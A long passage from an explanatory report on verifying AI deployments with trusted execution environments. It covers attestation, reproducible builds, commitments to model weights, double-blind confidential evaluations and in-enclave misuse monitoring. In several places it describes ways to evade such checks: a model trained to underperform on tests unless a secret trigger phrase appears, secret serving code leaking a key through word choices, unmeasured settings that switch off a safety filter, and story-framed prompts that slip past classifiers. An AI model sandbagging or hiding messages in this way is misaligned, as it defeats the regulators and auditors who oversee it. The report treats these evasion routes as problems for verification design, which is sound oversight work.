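Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to trusted execution environments themselves, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. The consultants found no indication that Meta could read messages during processing or keep them afterwards, but they did not attempt physical attacks or review NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. They also did not review the log filters and application containers, which were only proposals at the time but which Meta now describes as part of the system.

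Valid reports would not have revealed the two unmeasured inputs. The consultants worked on the code and on live machines, including with modified host software, and a regulator would need similar access to the developer's system. The regulator's task would also be harder because the consultants were looking for insiders who exploited Meta's mistakes, whereas the developer in the example decides what its measurement covers. If the setting that turns off a safety filter is in an unmeasured file, the auditor will see the same hash whether the filter is on or off. Even after finding the file, the auditor could not easily tell whether the developer had left it out by accident.

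### Evidence about the right machine

An attestation report can be genuine, recent and complete and still describe a different machine from the one that receives the data. Requests to a cloud service often pass through gateways and other equipment, and an encrypted connection may end at one of these instead of inside the protected environment. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) both discuss research showing that some established ways of combining attestation with encrypted connections do not guarantee that the attested machine is the one at the other end.

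Some proposed repairs tie the evidence more closely to the connection. WhatsApp's original design had no nonce (a random value used only once), so anyone who broke into a protected machine once could have kept using its report indefinitely. Meta now puts a nonce from each new connection into the report. Trail of Bits advises designers to go further and have the chip sign a value derived from the whole opening exchange, in which the two sides agree on their encryption keys.

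TLSLatch, the system Gu and colleagues built, uses a similar idea. In the current version of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, each side normally generates a new secret number for each connection (x for the client and y for the server). They exchange the public values gˣ and gʸ, and both can then calculate gˣʸ, from which they derive the encryption keys. TLSLatch attests that the server's value for the connection originated inside the protected environment. Software on the client's side holds back outgoing data until it has checked the attestation. A thief with the server's long-term certificate key could not pass the check with a value generated elsewhere.

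TLSLatch requires no changes to the application, so an operator could add it to existing services. The prototype ran on Hygon processors, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. Small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an alternative that puts one encrypted connection inside another, so speed is a poor reason to leave a connection weakly bound to its attestation evidence.

An attestation shows what software a genuine chip is running, but not where the chip is or who looks after it. That matters because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to break its protection. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine reads the chip's unique identifier and issues a signed certificate for it. The client then checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware.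 Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD gives registered cloud providers signing keys that link an attestation report to the provider.

An owner's certificate is useful to a WhatsApp user who trusts Meta to guard its buildings. It is much less useful to a regulator, because the owner may be the party under investigation, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attacks by people with physical access to the organisation's machines. But inspectors could use the same CPU identifiers. If they visited the developer's datacentre and recorded every one, the auditor could later match each report to a machine the inspectors had seen.

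The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, already does something close to this. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Registering a machine can involve members witnessing it in person, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai counts this extra work as a disadvantage compared with a certificate that an owner can issue alone. It may be worthwhile when a prover and a verifier distrust each other, because neither can change the register alone.

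### The right to ask

In commercial systems, the party being attested usually decides who may request an attestation. WhatsApp's servers accept connections only from clients with an anonymous credential, which Meta issues to genuine copies of the app. Meta's equipment then chooses which server answers. Because the credential hides the user's identity, Meta cannot send a particular person's messages to a particular machine. An auditor, however, wants to choose which machine answers.

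Meta lets WhatsApp users switch on reports that list every protected machine that handled their data, with its attestation and certificates. Users could pass these reports to an auditor. But the reports cover only the machines that served those users, so a server that never handles WhatsApp messages will not appear.

A company that isn't required to provide attestations can stop responding to requests for them. Its silence might mean that the server was down for maintenance, the software didn't support attestation, or the company had something to hide. Gloria Z suggests that a company could let a treaty's auditors request attestations from all its deployments. If a law or treaty made this a right, the auditors could treat a missing response as a breach instead of guessing the reason for it.

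The auditor could also choose when to request an attestation. Suppose the developer replaces the approved software on a server with something else for two hours every night. A request at noon each day would never detect this. A request at a random time would have a 2/24, or about 8%, chance of detecting it, and one such request a day for 30 days would have a 1 − (11/12)³⁰, or about 93%, chance of detecting it at least once. The server would have to answer before the developer could restart the approved software, so the auditor's right to request attestations would need to include a short deadline. The auditor would also need a list of chip identifiers, or the developer could have a different machine answer.

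Each report takes a few milliseconds, so the auditor could request one from each of the developer's 900 eight-GPU environments every day. The reports would not reveal the developer's model, since they contain only hashes, version numbers, settings and identifiers. The list of identifiers would reveal how many machines the developer has, which a company might accept more readily than a government. The auditor would still learn nothing about machines missing from the list or other work running beside the attested virtual machine.

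### Who judges the evidence

Somebody also has to decide whether a report is good enough. The IETF, which sets internet standards, separates three roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*: the machine that produces evidence, the party that appraises it against a policy, and the party that relies on the result. In the draft standard *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect everyone who relies on such evidence to be able to appraise it. They expect people to leave this to a specialist service, which gets its reference values from manufacturers, distributors or device owners.

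This division of labour suits a customer who trusts the service, but it is risky for a regulator because the appraiser may belong to the operator and the reference values may come from the developer. Sakurai, for instance, appraised a server in Microsoft's cloud using the attestation service that Microsoft runs for that cloud. If the auditor in the example received only a "pass" from such a service, the regulator would again be taking the operator's word.

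Some companies have begun to separate the roles. In June 2026, DigiCert, which issues security certificates, announced that it would independently attest to workloads and machines in Google's cloud. The announcement, relayed in Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments*, describes DigiCert as a neutral third party. DigiCert is not the operator, but it developed the service with Google over a year, and the announcement does not specify who decides which software passes. An appraiser for a regulator would need the signed reports, its own reference values and income that does not depend on the companies it checks.

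An independent appraiser could also set stricter standards than the company would choose. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's system used a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with known flaws. Meta kept it because the latest version was noticeably slower and because it saw no realistic way to exploit the remaining flaw, which it considered minor. That may well have been sensible, but Meta was weighing its own system's performance against a risk to its users. The appraiser could refuse to pass the old version after a fixed date. Garcia-Tobin and Knight expect certifiers and regulators to take on more of this work as the technology matures. They think several linked appraisal services will probably be necessary, because few customers could deal with every manufacturer.

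The appraiser would have most power if its approval were required to release the decryption key for the weights. The developer's key server would send out the key only after an independent "pass", so the approved arrangement could not start without one. The developer would then depend on the appraiser's competence and good faith, since a technical fault or a politically motivated refusal could stop its service. The requirement would also cover only copies of the weights encrypted under that key, and the developer, having trained the model, may well have another copy.

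## Can software be checked by outsiders if its owner keeps it secret?

An appraiser can reject any software that isn't on its list, but someone first has to decide what belongs on the list. In the example, the regulator could not tell from its tests whether the developer's software also keeps copies of users' questions or turns off a safety filter for certain customers. To find out, someone has to examine the program itself, and the developer has reasons to resist. Its serving code contains methods that make its answers cheaper than its rivals', its training code contains the methods that produced the model, and the weights are even more sensitive than the code.

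### From source code to the measured file

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that the machine runs. Programmers can read source code, but people can read a binary only with great effort. The chip measures the binary, and the auditor receives a signed attestation containing its hash. A developer could publish harmless source code for its server but run a version with a few added lines that store every question. The signature would be genuine and the hash would match the running binary, but the published source code would not be the code that produced it. Gloria Z therefore argues that a hash and open source code mean little without build provenance, which is evidence that a particular binary came from particular source code.

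The best evidence is a reproducible build. The developer publishes the source code with the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and build scripts, each identified by a hash. The auditor compiles everything on its own machine and hashes the result. If the hash matches the one in the attestation, the server is running what that source code produces, and the auditor does not have to trust the developer's build machines.

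Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the time of day into the binary, which is enough to change the hash. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, describes three common stages in building software for a TEE: compiling the program, putting it into a container image, and packaging or signing that image. All three have to be reproducible, which can be done. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Intel provides source code, extensive documentation and reproducible builds for the software modules behind TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines.

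A weaker substitute is to have an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, run the build and sign a statement that links the binary to its source. The auditor must then trust that service. Another is to have an analyst compare the binary with the source code using specialised tools, which would take a long time for a large program.

A reproducible build can still be compromised by the tools used to make it. If everyone downloads the same corrupted compiler, their builds will match but all contain the same hidden flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that build tools for Intel's SGX had been downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

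### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further than most companies in opening an AI service to inspection. Its Private Cloud Compute answers requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple's account of the original 2024 design, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers built on Apple's own chips.

When Apple releases a new version of the server software, it enters the software's measurements in a transparency log, a public record that Apple can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. A user's device gets a list of available servers and checks their attestations against the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can decrypt it. Apple could start a server with unlisted software, but no device would send it any data. Apple could also list software that misuses data, but that would leave permanent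 evidence.

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For four releases a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is:

root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

Changing any release changes the root, so anyone who kept the old root would notice. To prove that release a is in the log, the keeper of the log supplies only H(b) and the combined hash of c and d. For a thousand releases, a proof takes about ten hashes, which a phone can check easily. A dishonest keeper could still show one list to the public and another to a chosen victim, so people who rely on a log need to compare the roots they receive.

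Apple also promised to publish the software itself, including the operating system, applications and all relevant executables. It does so within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available. A harmful release could therefore be in use for weeks before any outsider saw it, although Apple could not later deny having used it.

*Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools that Apple released later in 2024. Researchers can run a published version of the server software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and 16 gigabytes of memory, send it test requests, and modify it to see how it responds. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that exposes users' requests, and up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation does not cover.

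Apple keeps most of the source code private, but has released some components under a limited licence, including the program that produces and checks attestations and the one that filters the logs leaving a server. Researchers can study the rest only as binaries. This avoids the problem of build provenance, because they have the same file that the chip measured, but they must work out what the program does from machine instructions. Before Apple released anything, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that such analysis would be "difficult, if not impossible" for Apple's custom AI hardware.

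Apple does not list the weights of its production models among the material it publishes, and it gives researchers demonstration models instead. Some of a server's behaviour also depends on settings and files that Apple can change while the server is running, so a researcher who has studied the published software still needs to know what the settings can change. Apple's security guide has a chapter on these settings and an appendix on the programs that read them, according to a copy of its contents page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

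In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's datacentres, with processors from Intel and GPUs from NVIDIA. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries there too, and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. The promise covers the host's software, which ordinary confidential computing treats as untrusted and leaves unexamined. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple developed open-source host software for this purpose. At launch, Apple said it would phase in all the protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year.

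### Google's Private AI Compute

For its own AI features, Google runs a separate service that sends requests from devices such as Pixel phones to Gemini models in the cloud. Google disclosed much less to the public with the first release, which is described in its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute, first release |
|---|---|---|
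| Hashes of server software | in a public log | in a public ledger |
| Server binaries | public within 90 days | open to outside auditors |
| Source code | public for certain components | open to outside auditors |
| Who checks the servers | the user's device, against the log | the device checks the front-end server; Google's systems check those behind it |
| Inspection of attestations by outside experts | possible with published tools | planned |

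The public can learn from Google's ledger that a file with a certain hash exists, but not what the file does. An auditor who has reviewed the files can hash them and confirm that they are on the ledger. But Google's systems compare the servers' attestations with reference values that Google keeps internally, so even the auditor relies on Google to reject other software.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes several reviews of selected aspects, which began in the spring. NCC Group published its report in November. The full report (NCC Group, 2025) mentions a source code review of the front-end server and an examination of the ledger's cryptography. Trail of Bits also lists a review of the system dated September 2026.

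### What a frontier developer could copy

The developer in the example could keep a log like Apple's and publish its own binaries, but a regulator would learn less from them than an iPhone user learns from Apple's. Apple's promises are about privacy, and researchers can look for code that stores a user's request even if they know little about the model. A regulator wants to know which model is answering and whether it passed its tests.

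Apple's log also depends on Apple's devices, which check it before they send anything. The developer's customers use web browsers and their own programs, and Apple notes that browsers have no widely deployed way to make such a check. The developer would need to enforce the log another way. Its key server could do this by releasing the key for the weights only to software in the log.

Training software is harder to disclose than the software that serves models. Apple designed its system to answer requests, and the software for that can stay much the same for some time. A company developing new models changes its training code constantly, and each published version would show rivals what it was trying. The developer therefore has to decide how much to disclose and to whom. It could choose one of four arrangements, or use different ones for different parts of its software.

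### Publishing everything

If the developer published all its code with reproducible builds, the regulator, independent researchers and other governments could read it without asking permission, and none of them would have to trust a reviewer chosen by someone else. Publishing source code is already common for the lower layers of confidential computing. The *Transparency Framework* notes that AMD has released the source code of its SEV firmware and that Arm has done the same for its Trusted Firmware.

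A developer that published its code would lose whatever advantage the code gives it. Publishing the weights would do more harm, because anyone could then run the model without safety filters and the developer could never withdraw the weights. In the example, it would also break the rule against wide release before the tests. Full publication is therefore realistic only for software, and it proves little unless someone competent reads the code. The *Transparency Framework* finds that open-source releases and professional audits vary greatly in quality and coverage.

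### Review under secrecy

The developer could instead let a vetted reviewer read the code under a duty of secrecy, as Google did with NCC Group. The reviewer would tell the regulator which hashes belong to acceptable software without revealing the code, and the auditor would look for those hashes in attestations.

Outside reviewers can check secret software only if they compile it themselves or compare their own build with the developer's. If they read the code but accept a finished binary from the developer, they can't tell whether the binary was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one interested party controls the build, the others can no longer trust the software.

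The developer's main risk is a leak, because a reviewer who learns a clever method cannot forget it and may later work for a competitor. The regulator has to worry that the reviewer did not see everything, since a company that hires its own reviewer can leave components it does not want examined out of the contract. An audit as thorough as the one of WhatsApp's system also takes longer than the interval between releases, so reviews fall behind. A reviewer could save time by reading only the changes, but would need continuous access to the code.

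### A public shell around secret code

A third arrangement splits the software into a small public outer program and the valuable parts, which run inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a version of this for serving models. Their outer program is a general-purpose loader, which contains no secrets because anyone who obtained it could reverse-engineer it. After a key server releases the model's key, the loader decrypts the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) and carries out those operations on the user's input. The developer, the cloud company and the users can all read the loader's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect one loader to work for many models and to need few changes, so reviewers would not often have a new version to check.

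A regulator can read the loader's public code to learn what the hidden part can do. For example, the loader might give the model no network connection, pass every answer through a filter, and record the hash of each model it loads. The developer reveals little beyond the loader, although attackers can search its code for a flaw that exposes the weights.

A loader that accepts only a description of the model may be much slower, because it would exclude the specialised code that companies write to get the most out of their GPUs. AI software also often compiles new code while running. Trail of Bits notes that Apple avoided this practice because it creates openings for attackers. If the loader accepted secret GPU code to save time, the regulator would know the limits on that code but not what it did within them.

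Those limits cannot be perfect, because the secret code has to produce answers. If it can choose between two equally good words at 20 places in an answer, it can pass 20 hidden bits to an accomplice posing as a user, and 13 such answers could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The outer program could reduce this danger by starting a fresh copy of the secret code for each request, so that the code never holds one user's data while answering another, but this would take more computing time.

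### Committing to the weights

The developer could also keep the weights entirely secret and publish a commitment to them, a hash that binds it to one particular file. Today's largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, but a hash of 64 characters can identify every one of them. A plain hash lets anyone with a copy of a suspected model check whether the developer is using it. To prevent this, the developer can add a secret random number r:

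commitment = H(r ‖ weights)

The protected software needs both r and the weights to reproduce this value. The regulator can compare the commitment from its tests with those in later attestations, as it would with plain hashes.

Alongside the commitment, the developer would disclose selected properties, such as the number of parameters, the amount of computation used in training, or the scores on safety tests. The developer risks little by doing so, though a rival might learn something from the model's size. The hash identifies the weights but does not prove any of these properties. Unless someone measures them on the committed weights, the regulator has only the developer's word for them.

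The label itself can also be faulty. Gloria Z gives the example of a developer who wants to hide the architecture and therefore leaves the order of the weights unspecified. Suppose a tiny model contains the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, which its software arranges in a square table. Filling the table row by row gives a different model from filling it column by column:

| How the software fills the table | Resulting table | Output for the input (1, 0) |
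|---|---|---|
| row by row | (1, 2) above (3, 4) | (1, 3) |
| column by column | (1, 3) above (2, 4) | (1, 2) |

The four numbers have the same hash in both arrangements, so the developer of a real model could test one arrangement and serve the other. To prevent this, the commitment has to fix the shape and order of the weights and the number format in which the chips finally use them.

It also has to cover parts of the system outside the weights. These include the tokeniser, which splits text into the fragments a model processes, any small add-on files that alter the model, and the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer can commit to each part separately, with its own random number, and then hash the results together:

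commitment = H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ c₃ ‖ c₄)

If the regulator asked about the standing instructions, the developer could reveal them and their random number, along with the other three hashes. The regulator could then check that the instructions belonged to the committed system without seeing the rest of it.

Updates are as difficult to check for weights as for other software. If the developer retrains the model slightly to correct its tone, the regulator needs new tests or other evidence to rule out the possibility that the developer has substituted a different model.

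### Are the weights only data?

Most of these arrangements assume that a verifier can judge a system without seeing its weights. Gloria Z argues that keeping the model and the user's input private need not prevent anyone from checking the software, because both are only numbers on which the software performs arithmetic. If a program multiplies tables of numbers and returns the result to the user, changing one of those numbers from 0.2 to 0.3 will not make it open a network connection.

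The argument is convincing when the question is about privacy and the system is a simple chatbot. It is weaker for an AI agent, whose software treats some of the model's output as commands, for example to search the web or send an email. This means the weights influence where a user's information goes. A verifier can still check which tools the software offers and what data they can reach, but not how the model will use them. The workloads that Apple is moving to Google's datacentres include such agents.

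A model's dangerous abilities depend mostly on its weights, but a regulator cannot read a file of a trillion weights and work out whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The regulator has to run the model, which it may be able to do without taking a copy. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

Gloria Z also gives the counterargument that people may not be able to judge whether the software is correct from a partial view of it, because serving a large model involves much more than arithmetic. A commercial service may store parts of earlier conversations to save time, fetch documents from other systems, or send different requests to different models. If a secret program in front of the public loader sent one customer's requests elsewhere, an auditor who had read only the loader would find nothing wrong, because the loader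 would still correctly record the hash of an approved model.

This is a good objection to keeping the surrounding code secret, but a weaker one to keeping the weights secret. The developer in the example could commit to its weights, publish the loader, and let a vetted reviewer read everything between the loader and the user. The regulator would then depend on the reviewer for the part of the system most likely to change and hardest to understand. Two rival states would also have to agree on the reviewer.

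## Can a model be tested, or a rule enforced, inside the protected environment?

A regulator can test a model without taking a copy of it if the test questions are sent to where the weights are held. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that asks the model the questions and marks its answers. The program runs inside a TEE with the weights and the questions, and outputs only the agreed result, signed by the hardware.

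Without a protected environment, one side has to hand over something valuable. If the regulator types its questions into the developer's ordinary service, the developer can keep them and train its next model to pass, which researchers call benchmark contamination. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log have long kept outside testers' questions confidential, but a tester has no way to check such a promise. If the developer instead sends its weights to the regulator, it risks losing its main asset. The most advanced commercial models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train by early 2025, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), which also reports growing concern that stolen weights threaten national security.

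### A confidential test, step by step

Suppose the regulator in the example has 1,000 secret questions about making biological weapons. The model's score is the number of questions on which it gives real help, and it fails if the score is too high.

The developer first supplies a small, harmless model that accepts input in the same form as the real one, and the regulator supplies a few invented questions. The regulator's programmers can then write and debug the test program without seeing the real weights, and the developer's engineers can try it out without seeing the real questions.

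Both sides then approve the program's hash after reading the code, which they must do carefully because the program will have access to both secrets. A dishonest programmer could hide fragments of the weights in the results or pass the questions to the developer. The review is easier if the result has a narrow form. A score from 0 to 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, while the weights of a large model run to trillions of bits. If the two sides want more detailed statistics, the program can use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any single record. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists differential privacy among the techniques that OpenMined's software can combine with TEEs.

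Next, a confidential virtual machine starts with the approved program, and each side requests an attestation. If the measurements match, the developer sends its weights and the regulator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this virtual machine can decrypt them. The program asks the questions, marks the answers, and passes the score to the chip along with commitments to the two inputs. The chip signs them together with its measurement of the program:

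signed result = Sign(measurement ‖ commitment to model ‖ commitment to questions ‖ score)

The virtual machine then erases its memory and shuts down.

| | What the developer learns | What the regulator learns | What the cloud company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | already has them | a commitment | nothing |
| Questions | a commitment | already has them | nothing |
| Model's answers | nothing | as much as the two sides agreed | nothing |
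| Score | only if the two sides agreed | yes | nothing |

The cloud company still sees that a job ran and how long it took. The answers need as much protection from the developer as the questions do, because the developer could usually guess a question from its answer.

The developer may find it hard to accept a failing score on questions it can't read. It might suspect that the questions were unfair, or that the program counted a polite refusal as help. The commitment to the questions gives the developer some protection. If the two sides have named an arbitrator, the regulator could show the arbitrator the questions, and the arbitrator could hash them to confirm that they were the ones in the test. The arbitrator could also check whether a rival company faced the same questions.

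### The 2024 pilot

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried out this procedure with Anthropic and OpenMined in 2024 without putting any real secrets at risk. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's tests.

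Each organisation stored its asset and a mock version on its own servers, using OpenMined's PySyft software. The TEE ran on a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A researcher at either organisation could write a test in Python and submit it with policies on what the test could use, when it could run and who could see the output. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and policies, and could check the TEE through attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. After both sides signed, PySyft moved both assets into the TEE, ran the test, and delivered the result only to the researcher who had started it. Both organisations could see every action in a log.

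The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The transfer, the computation and the delivery of the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues therefore think the approval process most needs research. They put the slowdown from the GPU's protection at under 5% and give no financial cost. Participants found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and wanted something closer to the padlock icon browsers show for a secure connection.

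The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint computation in half an hour, but much weaker evidence about testing a large model. GPT-2 fits on a single GPU, while a frontier model needs many, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model. The outside researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. A serious test would also need far more questions. If a model gave dangerous help 1% of the time, a tester asking five questions would miss it 95% of the time, and would need to ask about 300 to cut that to 5%.

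### A trial with a commercial model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The tests ran in GPU TEEs on Google's cloud. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

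Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous. It is the smallest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 models, which were already more than a year old, so the trial does not show how well the method would work for the largest models. The announcements from Google and OpenMined are about confidentiality and do not give the model's scores.

In this trial, Google both built the model and ran the cloud in which the testers examined it. In 2024, the cloud belonged to Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. According to Trask and colleagues, it should not matter who the host is, because the TEE keeps the host out. But in 2026 the testers relied on the TEE to keep out a company that had the machines in its own buildings and could have gained from seeing the questions.

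More trials are likely. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

A model may refuse to answer a question, or answer badly, even though it has the relevant knowledge, so some proposals let the auditor do more than ask questions. Tinfoil (2026), which sells TEE hosting, describes its work with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on tests that give the auditor limited access to the model's inner workings. The test program can record activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, or alter them and measure how the answers change. The auditor might then find signs of knowledge that the model does not show in its answers.

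Activations also reveal much more about a model than a score does. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token. A test with 500,000 tokens of answers would generate 500 billion numbers, comparable to the number of weights in a large model. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the TEE. The test program could analyse the activations inside the TEE and release only a summary, but the developer would have to review a more complicated program before approving it.

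### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could pass the test with one model and then serve a different one to the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties when countries test each other's models. It proposes running both the test and the public service in TEEs and checking that the code and weights are the same. The auditor can do this by comparing commitments.

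In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues combine the two steps. Auditors run safety benchmarks inside a TEE without the developer disclosing its model, and users can later verify that the model they are using passed. The researchers tested a prototype on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. They acknowledge that the scheme still depends on the companies that make the hardware. Gloria Z notes that research on such protocols has used small models inside the CPU's protected environment, and that the methods still need trials on frontier models and in commercial services.

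The tested system should differ from the public one in some respects. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities will want to turn off the safety filter that the public service uses, because users may later find a way around it. The regulator may also want to give the model tools that the developer plans to add, such as web search. If the developer has made separate commitments to the weights, the filter and the standing instructions, the auditor can require the weights to match and check the other parts against separate lists of approved versions.

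Even identical weights can behave differently in the test and in use. A developer could train a model to answer dangerous questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase were ten random words, a thousand ordinary test questions would almost certainly not include it, and the model would pass. The hashes of the tested and deployed weights would match, yet any customer who knew the phrase would get the model's full abilities. Access to the model's activations or an inspection of its training data might reveal the trick, but neither is certain to.

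Part of the problem is with testing itself, and hardware can't solve that part. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if the test is secure and the model is the right one. Baker and colleagues add that proving a model scored low on a particular test does not establish that the test addresses the danger that worried policymakers.

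The matching commitments also cover only the copies of the model that run on attested servers. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a stricter arrangement, in which the weights stay confidential from the beginning of training and even their owner cannot read them directly. It is meant to prevent theft by the most capable attackers, including nation-states. It could also help a regulator, because the developer would have no readable copy to run elsewhere, provided the TEE released the weights only to approved software. Scher and Thiergart suggest a less technical way to monitor every copy of a deployed model: use strong security to keep the weights inside one datacentre, and watch that datacentre closely.

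### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

A test before release cannot stop people from misusing the model afterwards. AI companies usually deal with this through automated filters and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. If the developer in the example moved its service into TEEs, its investigators could no longer read the conversations.

Gloria Z argues against those who conclude that private AI services are too dangerous to allow. She proposes that the attested software should apply the rules, so that every request goes through access checks, safety classifiers and logging inside the TEE. A classifier here is a smaller model that estimates whether a text belongs to a forbidden category.

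In the example, a request to the chatbot might go through these stages:

1. The software checks that the user is allowed to use the model. A separate identity service could supply a signed statement that the user is over 18, or is a licensed biologist, without giving a name. The user could also supply a zero-knowledge proof of age.
2. A classifier reads the prompt and either passes it on, blocks it or flags it.
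3. The model writes an answer, and another classifier reads that before it leaves.
4. The software records some facts about the request, such as the time, the amount of computation and whether a classifier flagged it, but not the text.
5. At regular intervals, it adds a summary of these records to a transparency log.

The auditor can then confirm from an attestation that the server started with this software. But Gloria Z points out that a program can be present without running. Whoever reviews the code has to establish that no request to the model can bypass the classifier and that no setting turns it off.

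Outsiders could check this kind of monitoring more thoroughly than the ordinary kind. Today, if a developer says that it filters every request, a regulator has to take its word or demand internal records. The developer could quietly exempt a large customer, or use a weaker classifier at busy times to save money. If the classifier and its settings were part of the attested software, either change would produce a different measurement. Users, or someone they trust, could also find out what the software does with their conversations. Gloria Z suggests that the same method could even show that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance.

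This argument is convincing about whether a particular server applied the rules, but the regulator would still need to test whether the classifier works well.

### What happens to a flagged conversation

The software's simplest response is to refuse to answer, which does not require anyone to see the conversation. But a determined user will try other wordings, and the developer may want to close the account. Under Gloria Z's proposal, flagged material goes to a second private AI system, which decides what to do. That system has its own policies, including rules on privacy.

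A second stage could reduce the number of conversations that people might need to see. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and the first classifier flags one in a thousand, the second system receives 10,000. If it clears 99% of those, 100 remain. The second system could suspend the accounts involved itself, or it could release the conversations to human investigators. If it released them, the developer could no longer promise that nobody will ever read a conversation, but it could still promise that people will read only those that two known classifiers have flagged. The software could also publish the number released each day, so that outsiders would notice if it rose from 100 to 100,000.

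The operator controls the network, so it could block the reports as they leave the TEE. To prevent this, the software could stop answering users until it receives a signed receipt for each report. The recipient could then shut down the service by withholding receipts, so a regulator that wanted the reports might have to accept strict limits on its own conduct.

### Old filters and missing context

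Users keep finding new ways to get past classifiers, for example by presenting a dangerous request as part of a story. A developer that can read conversations may notice a new trick within hours and retrain its classifier the same day. When conversations are private, the developer sees only what the classifier flagged, which excludes the tricks that succeeded. It would have to learn about those from volunteers, paid testers or services that are not confidential.

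The regulator would also have to approve each improved classifier. If approval takes two weeks, the trick will keep working during that time. The regulator could shorten the delay by approving the surrounding code once and letting the developer change the classifier's weights as often as it likes, as long as the developer records each new hash in the transparency log.

This would be faster but less safe. A classifier that detects questions about nerve gas can have the same code and kind of output as one that detects criticism of the government. The log would show that the weights had changed, but not what the new classifier was trained to detect. A compromise would let the developer install an update at once, but the software would automatically return to the old version after, say, 14 days unless reviewers had approved the new one. The reviewers could test each version inside a TEE, as the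 regulator tests the main model, with examples of both dangerous requests and legitimate political speech.

Publishing the classifier would let anyone examine it, but people planning misuse could then test prompts on their own machines until they found a wording that evaded it. If the developer keeps it secret, users can't check for themselves what it reports. The developer would probably have to show it to a vetted reviewer bound to secrecy, as with other sensitive parts of its software.

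A classifier also has less information than a human investigator. A question about growing a particular bacterium might come from a student, a vaccine company or a terrorist. An investigator at an ordinary AI company can look at the user's earlier conversations, payment details and other accounts, while a confidential service deliberately separates much of this information. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that users should ideally be able to check that the system does not save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. In such a system, a misuser could split a dangerous project into ten innocent-looking conversations, and no classifier would process them together.

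The developer could make an exception by storing each user's history for 30 days, encrypted so that only the attested classifier could read it. This would catch some split requests, but the service would then hold private conversations that a software flaw could expose. The classifier would also miss a user who spread requests across ten accounts, unless the identity check could recognise the same person each time. Confidential monitoring is therefore much better at catching requests that are plainly dangerous on their own than at finding someone whose intent to misuse the model shows only in a pattern of behaviour.

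### From reporting misuse to surveillance

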